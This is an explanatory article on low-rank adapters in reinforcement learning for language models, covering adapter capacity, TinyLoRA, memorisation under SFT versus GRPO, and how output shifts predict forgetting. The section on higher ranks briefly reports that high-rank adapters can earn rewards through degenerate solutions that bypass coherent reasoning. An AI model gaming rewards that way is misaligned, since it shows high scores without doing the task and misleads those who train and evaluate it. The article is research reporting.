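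Thinking Machines also applies the estimate to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with RL. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result.

The one-bit limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods. If an RL method also trained the model to predict what it will observe, the model could learn much more from each episode.

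A small number of bits also doesn't guarantee a low rank, and neither does a low intrinsic dimension. The argument shows that an adapter has enough capacity for what RL teaches, but experiments are needed to determine whether a low-rank update can produce the right behaviour.

### RL with rank-one adapters

Thinking Machines used reinforcement learning (RL) to train the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). It chose Llama over Qwen because Qwen's pretraining data had already improved its mathematics, which makes it harder to see what RL adds. On both datasets, LoRA matched the best accuracy of full fine-tuning to within the noise of RL, even at rank one. LoRA also worked well over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning.

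A larger experiment used Qwen3-8B-Base and DeepMath, a dataset of about 103,000 generally harder problems. At the best learning rate for each setting, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning had almost identical learning curves. Their results were also similar on problems outside the training data from the AIME, a difficult school competition. With both methods, the models learned to write longer answers, check their work and go back when an approach failed.

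Capacity alone doesn't explain one result from the same study. In RL on the competition problems, adapters on only the attention matrices did worse than adapters on only the MLP matrices. Yet even at rank one, an attention adapter for this Llama model has about 850,000 weights. Tan and colleagues measured 0.53 bits per weight for attention adapters on a small Qwen model. At that rate, the Llama adapter could hold about 450,000 bits, more than the 320,000 that training supplied, so where the adapter acts must matter for some other reason.

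### Training 13 numbers

TinyLoRA, the method that Morris and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, makes the adapter much smaller still. It changes each weight matrix to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V hold the matrix's r strongest singular directions and their strengths, the Pᵢ are fixed random matrices, and v₁ to vᵤ are the only trained numbers. The main experiments use r = 2.

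Training one number per matrix would still mean training 196 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B, which has seven matrices in each of its 28 layers. TinyLoRA reduces this by making several matrices share the same trained number. If up to 16 matrices share each number, 13 numbers cover all 196 matrices and take up 26 bytes when stored at 16 bits each.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the grade-school problems, using GRPO and SFT separately. They tried seven learning rates at each update size and averaged the results over three runs. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

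| Trained numbers | RL (GRPO) | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

Supervised fine-tuning worked best with updates of at least a million trained parameters. The researchers report that it needed 100 to 1,000 times as many trained parameters as reinforcement learning to reach the same performance.

They suggest that RL separates useful information from noise more cleanly than SFT does. Suppose that half of a model's correct answers begin with "First" and half do not. The reward doesn't depend on the opening, so over many samples the pushes towards each roughly cancel. A supervised target that begins with "First" pushes the model towards that word whether or not it helps. SFT therefore uses part of a small adapter's capacity on details that don't affect the score.

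However, this comparison changes the source of the training text as well as the objective. In RL the model learned from its own answers, while in SFT it learned from answers written by someone else. Part of the factor of 100 to 1,000 may therefore come from the source of the text, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT might behave differently if it used the model's own outputs.

Rank was not what limited TinyLoRA. Raising the rank r from 1 to 2 helped slightly, but higher values worsened performance, perhaps because a few trained numbers then had to control more directions.

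### Whether the model already had the skill

An update of 26 bytes, or 208 bits, can store about 26 characters of plain English text, which is too little to teach a model arithmetic. Nearly everything the tuned model uses to solve the problems must therefore already be in its frozen weights.

Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the model already has the knowledge and that training changes only its style, for example by making its answers longer, which is known to improve results on mathematics problems. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. The researchers mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

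The paper gives two scores for the untrained model on the same test, 76% in the comparison above and 88.2% in another section, where the baseline comes from earlier work. Against the higher baseline, training 13 numbers raised the score by only 3.6 points, to 91.8%. The lower baseline may be partly due to the wording of the prompt or the required answer format.

Harder tests leave more room for improvement. The next table shows average scores over six mathematics tests after RL on a harder training set. The last column is the share of full fine-tuning's gain that the small update achieved.

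| Model | Trained numbers | Before | After | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 40.3 | 50.1 | 55.2 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 196 | 40.3 | 53.2 | 55.2 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 16 | 32.7 | 37.1 | 48.0 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 252 | 32.7 | 45.0 | 48.0 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 196 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 59.5 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 392 | 37.2 | 52.8 | 59.5 | 70% |

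The scores for full fine-tuning also come from the earlier work, so the shares of the gain are approximate. Still, training a few hundred parameters achieved most of the gain in all three models, and the larger of the two Instruct models needed fewer parameters than the smaller one.

Prior exposure to the problems doesn't fully explain the gains, because Llama improved too. It reached 85% on the grade-school problems with about 500 trained parameters, and Thinking Machines' rank-one results on Llama don't depend on Qwen's pretraining data. But the size of update a task needs depends on how much the model still has to learn, so a tiny update can be enough for a difficult task if the model learned most of what it needs during pretraining. The experiments therefore don't show that RL could teach unfamiliar facts with an equally small update.

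### SFT and GRPO in the same adapter

Tan and colleagues compared GRPO and SFT using the same rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with three passes through the same 2,000 training prompts. In GRPO, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt. One task was adding three-digit numbers, which the model did correctly 77% of the time before training. Training raised accuracy to 94% with GRPO and to between 93.5% and 96% with SFT.

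To measure memorisation, Tan and colleagues calculated how many bits the adapter saved when encoding the correct answers to its training problems, then subtracted the bits it saved on 2,000 similar problems it had not trained on. The second amount reflects general skill at addition, so the difference should come from the training examples. Because one set of problems might be easier than the other, they corrected for this by repeating the measurement with control adapters trained on neither set. The results are in bits, averaged over three runs.

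| Objective | Difference after training | Difference in controls | Specific to the training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 215 | 22 | about 193 |
| GRPO | 113 | 55 | about 57 |

SFT stored about three times as much about its training examples at roughly equal accuracy. The exact ratio is uncertain because the SFT controls varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 36 bits. Both amounts are tiny compared with the 4 million-plus bits this adapter could hold at 2 bits per weight. Both runs had the same rank limit and capacity, so the difference came from the training objective.

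The second task was reading ID numbers, with secrets planted in the training data. As with the eight-digit identifiers, SFT stored most (92%) of the information in a set of two-digit codes, and GRPO stored none.

### Why GRPO can still memorise

GRPO can store an answer of any length, provided that the model writes it during training, because the update makes the whole text of a rewarded answer more likely. The limit of one bit per answer applies only to the information in the score, so it doesn't explain why GRPO failed to store the codes.

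Suppose that a model writes the right answer with probability p. Storing that answer completely takes log₂(1/p) bits, and the model needs 1/p attempts on average before it first writes the answer. Each score carries H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The scores up to the first success carry H(p)/p bits on average, which is always at least log₂(1/p). This is enough information to identify an answer of any length, but the difficulty is the number of attempts needed.

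| Chance of writing the answer | Bits needed to store it | Attempts to the first success | Bits in those scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 0.38 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 1 in 90 million | 26.4 | 90 million | 27.9 |

The first row is for a typical addition problem. The model often writes the correct sum, and GRPO rewards it each time, which is how GRPO stored 57 bits about its training examples. The last row is for an eight-digit identifier, which the model never wrote during training.

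The two-digit codes fall in between. For each code that appeared 64 times in the data, between 0 and 10 of the model's 1,536 answers were correct. The number of bits needed to encode a code fell by 0.10 for codes that the model never wrote, and by 0.48 for the one it wrote ten times. The model still gave the codes a lower probability than a random guess among all two-digit numbers would, so these small improvements don't count as storage. With SFT, the same codes took at most 0.03 bits to encode.

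RL is therefore less likely to make a model memorise a customer's account number, but only because the model is unlikely to produce it during training. Tan and colleagues note that a model trained with GRPO might memorise more if training ran longer or if it often produced the sensitive text. They tested one small model on two artificial tasks.

### When a higher rank makes RL worse

*Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that a higher rank did harm in an experiment that trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on hard problems from DeepMath. If only capacity mattered, the extra rank might have been unnecessary but would not have done harm.

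| Rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

Accuracy declined slightly up to rank 64 and then collapsed. Changing the number of answers per problem to 4 or 16 did not restore the rank-256 adapter's accuracy. Each result in the table comes from a single random seed. A drop of nearly 70 points is too large to be ordinary noise, but the rank at which it occurs might change in other runs.

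According to *Structure Over Scale*, a high-rank adapter has enough freedom to earn rewards through degenerate solutions that bypass coherent reasoning. But full fine-tuning has even more freedom, and the paper finds only a milder form of the problem there. Thinking Machines did not find this problem when it trained the base version of the paper's model on DeepMath and tuned the learning rate for each rank.

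The updates may instead have become too large, as happens under Adam if α/r stays constant while the rank rises. A learning rate that works at rank 64 could then be too high at rank 128. The paper reports that DoRA and QuanTA, two adapters with a different structure, remained trainable over a wider range of settings, which suggests that LoRA's failure depends partly on the settings.

Even at a fixed rank, RL can fail because of the directions in which the adapter is initialised. *GeoRA* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that PiSSA and MiLoRA, which were designed for SFT, become unstable when used for RL.

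Other RL experiments failed at low rank. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights on one GPU for less than a day. Rank-8 adapters consistently failed, while adapters of much higher rank did better. Here too, the low-rank adapters are unlikely to have run out of capacity. A rank-8 adapter on all the linear layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B has about 9 million weights, enough to store one bit from each of 18 million answers, and one GPU is unlikely to generate that many in a day. The low-rank adapters may have learned too slowly for such a short run.

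A student project tested the capacity argument more directly by varying how much information the reward supplied. If the required rank depended on the amount of information, richer rewards should have needed higher ranks, but rank one matched full fine-tuning with every type of reward. Training became unstable only with the reward that scored individual steps of an answer. It stayed stable with the richest reward, which used feedback from a stronger model. However, a rank-one adapter has so much capacity that even the richest reward may not have filled it. The result therefore shows that capacity was not the limit in these runs, but it doesn't refute the capacity argument.

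### How rank affects the model's outputs

RL can change a model's output probabilities a lot without changing its accuracy. Researchers measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models, which is the average of log(p/q) over outputs sampled from the first model, where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second models give to each output. It is zero only if the two models give identical probabilities.

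In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 1 to 3 billion weights on the grade-school problems for 300 steps. The KL divergence from the original model increased with rank, and was about ten times higher at ranks 64 and above than at ranks 16 and below. Accuracy hardly changed. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, Llama solved 68.2% of the test problems at rank 4 and 68.0% at rank 128. Qwen's accuracy rose from 76.0% to 77.6%, and Gemma's from 48.2% to 52.3%.

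Rottman and colleagues also compared a rank-16 adapter with full fine-tuning on Gemma. Full fine-tuning moved the outputs at least ten times as far as the adapter did, and its reward fell to zero unless the training included the penalty. The adapter did equally well with or without the penalty. They conclude that a low rank can itself keep a model close to its starting behaviour.

They support this with a theorem about a network with a single layer. For a matrix with d rows and k columns, it gives an upper limit on the KL divergence that increases with

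(2√r + √d + √k)²

For a 2048 × 2048 matrix, this quantity grows by only 43% between rank 4 and rank 128. The full formula also contains an exponential, which can magnify the difference, but the theorem doesn't predict how far the outputs will move. It also assumes that both A and B start with random entries, whereas B normally starts at zero.

The learning rate is another possible explanation. Rottman and colleagues used a rate of 0.000005 at every rank, so higher-rank adapters may have made larger updates, depending on how α changed. If they used the same rate for full fine-tuning, it was probably much too high, since the best rate for full fine-tuning is usually at least ten times lower than LoRA's. They also ran each setting only once, so they describe their results as preliminary.

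### RL's Razor

How far the outputs move matters because it predicts forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They ran SFT and RL with many settings and compared models that had learned the new task equally well. RL left scores on older abilities nearly unchanged, while SFT reduced them substantially.

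Under both objectives, forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the original and tuned models, measured on inputs from the new task. This is surprising because the measurement uses no examples of the old tasks. For the language models, a fitted curve accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

To compare this measure with others, the researchers ran a much smaller experiment. They trained a three-layer network to recognise clothing and to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, then fine-tuned it only on the digits. For an even digit, any even number counted as correct, so many different sets of outputs could be perfectly accurate. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained.

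| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over the original model's outputs | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, averaged over the tuned model's outputs | 0.93 |
| Weights: spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights: squared changes, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Weights: sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Rank of the weight update | No value |

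Every update had full rank, so algebraic rank can't distinguish these models or predict how much each one forgets. The experiment didn't test the 90% rank or the effective rank, which might have differed between SFT and RL, and it didn't test LoRA. The size of the weight change did vary, but it predicted forgetting much less well than the KL divergence did.

### Why RL stays closer to the original model

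Suppose that the original network sees an even digit and gives each of the five even numbers a probability of 0.15 and each odd number 0.05. Training could make it perfectly accurate in two ways:

- It could drop the odd numbers and give each even number a probability of 0.2. The KL divergence, averaged over the tuned model's outputs, would be log₂(0.2/0.15), or 0.42 bits.
- It could learn to answer "0" for every even digit. The divergence would be log₂(1/0.15), or 2.74 bits.

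The first is the smallest possible change. To see why, write p for the original probabilities, p(S) for the total probability of all correct answers, and p′ for the probabilities after removing the wrong answers and rescaling the rest. Any set of probabilities q that includes only correct answers satisfies

KL(q, p) = KL(q, p′) − log₂ p(S)

The last term is the same for every q, and the first is smallest, at zero, when q equals p′.

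RL tends towards this solution because the model generates answers it was already likely to give, and the reward removes the wrong ones. SFT moves the model towards whatever answers the training data contain, such as "0" for every even digit. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training reaches the perfectly accurate solution closest to the starting model, under simplifying assumptions that real neural networks don't generally meet. The theorem also uses the version of KL divergence that was the slightly weaker predictor in the experiment.

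Several experiments support this explanation. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT with the labels that required the smallest change, the model forgot less than it did with RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model also gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as RL. So the answers the model learns from matter more than the choice between SFT and RL.

The experiments on the science questions tested the source of the answers separately from the use of wrong answers as negative examples. Training only on the model's own correct answers worked much like GRPO, while a method that used both right and wrong answers from outside sources behaved like SFT. RL's advantage therefore came from learning from the model's own answers. This supports the suspicion that part of TinyLoRA's advantage over SFT came from the source of the text.

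### Consequences for explanations based on low rank

Low rank isn't necessary for preserving old abilities, since the RL models in these experiments forgot little despite full-rank updates. LoRA may still reduce forgetting by limiting how much the outputs change, as the results of Rottman and colleagues suggest. Its effect would then be like that of a lower learning rate or a shorter run. This could also explain why the adapters that learned least in Biderman and colleagues' experiments forgot least.

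The low-rank form might also affect old tasks in a way that KL divergence on the new task doesn't capture. If a layer receives two inputs of equal length at right angles, one from the new task and one from an old task, the first step of full fine-tuning on the new input with plain gradient descent leaves the layer's output for the old one unchanged. LoRA first passes both inputs through the random matrix A, after which they are generally no longer at right angles. The step then changes the output for the old input too, typically by about 1/√r as much as for the new input, or a quarter as much at r = 16. These side effects can partly cancel over many examples, and Adam creates side effects in full fine-tuning as well, so the calculation doesn't show which method forgets more in practice.

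An experiment could settle this by training models with LoRA and with full fine-tuning on the same data, using many different settings, and plotting forgetting against KL divergence on the new task. If all the models fell on one curve, the low-rank form would matter only through its effect on the outputs. If LoRA models forgot more or less than fully fine-tuned models at the same divergence, the form of the update would itself affect forgetting.
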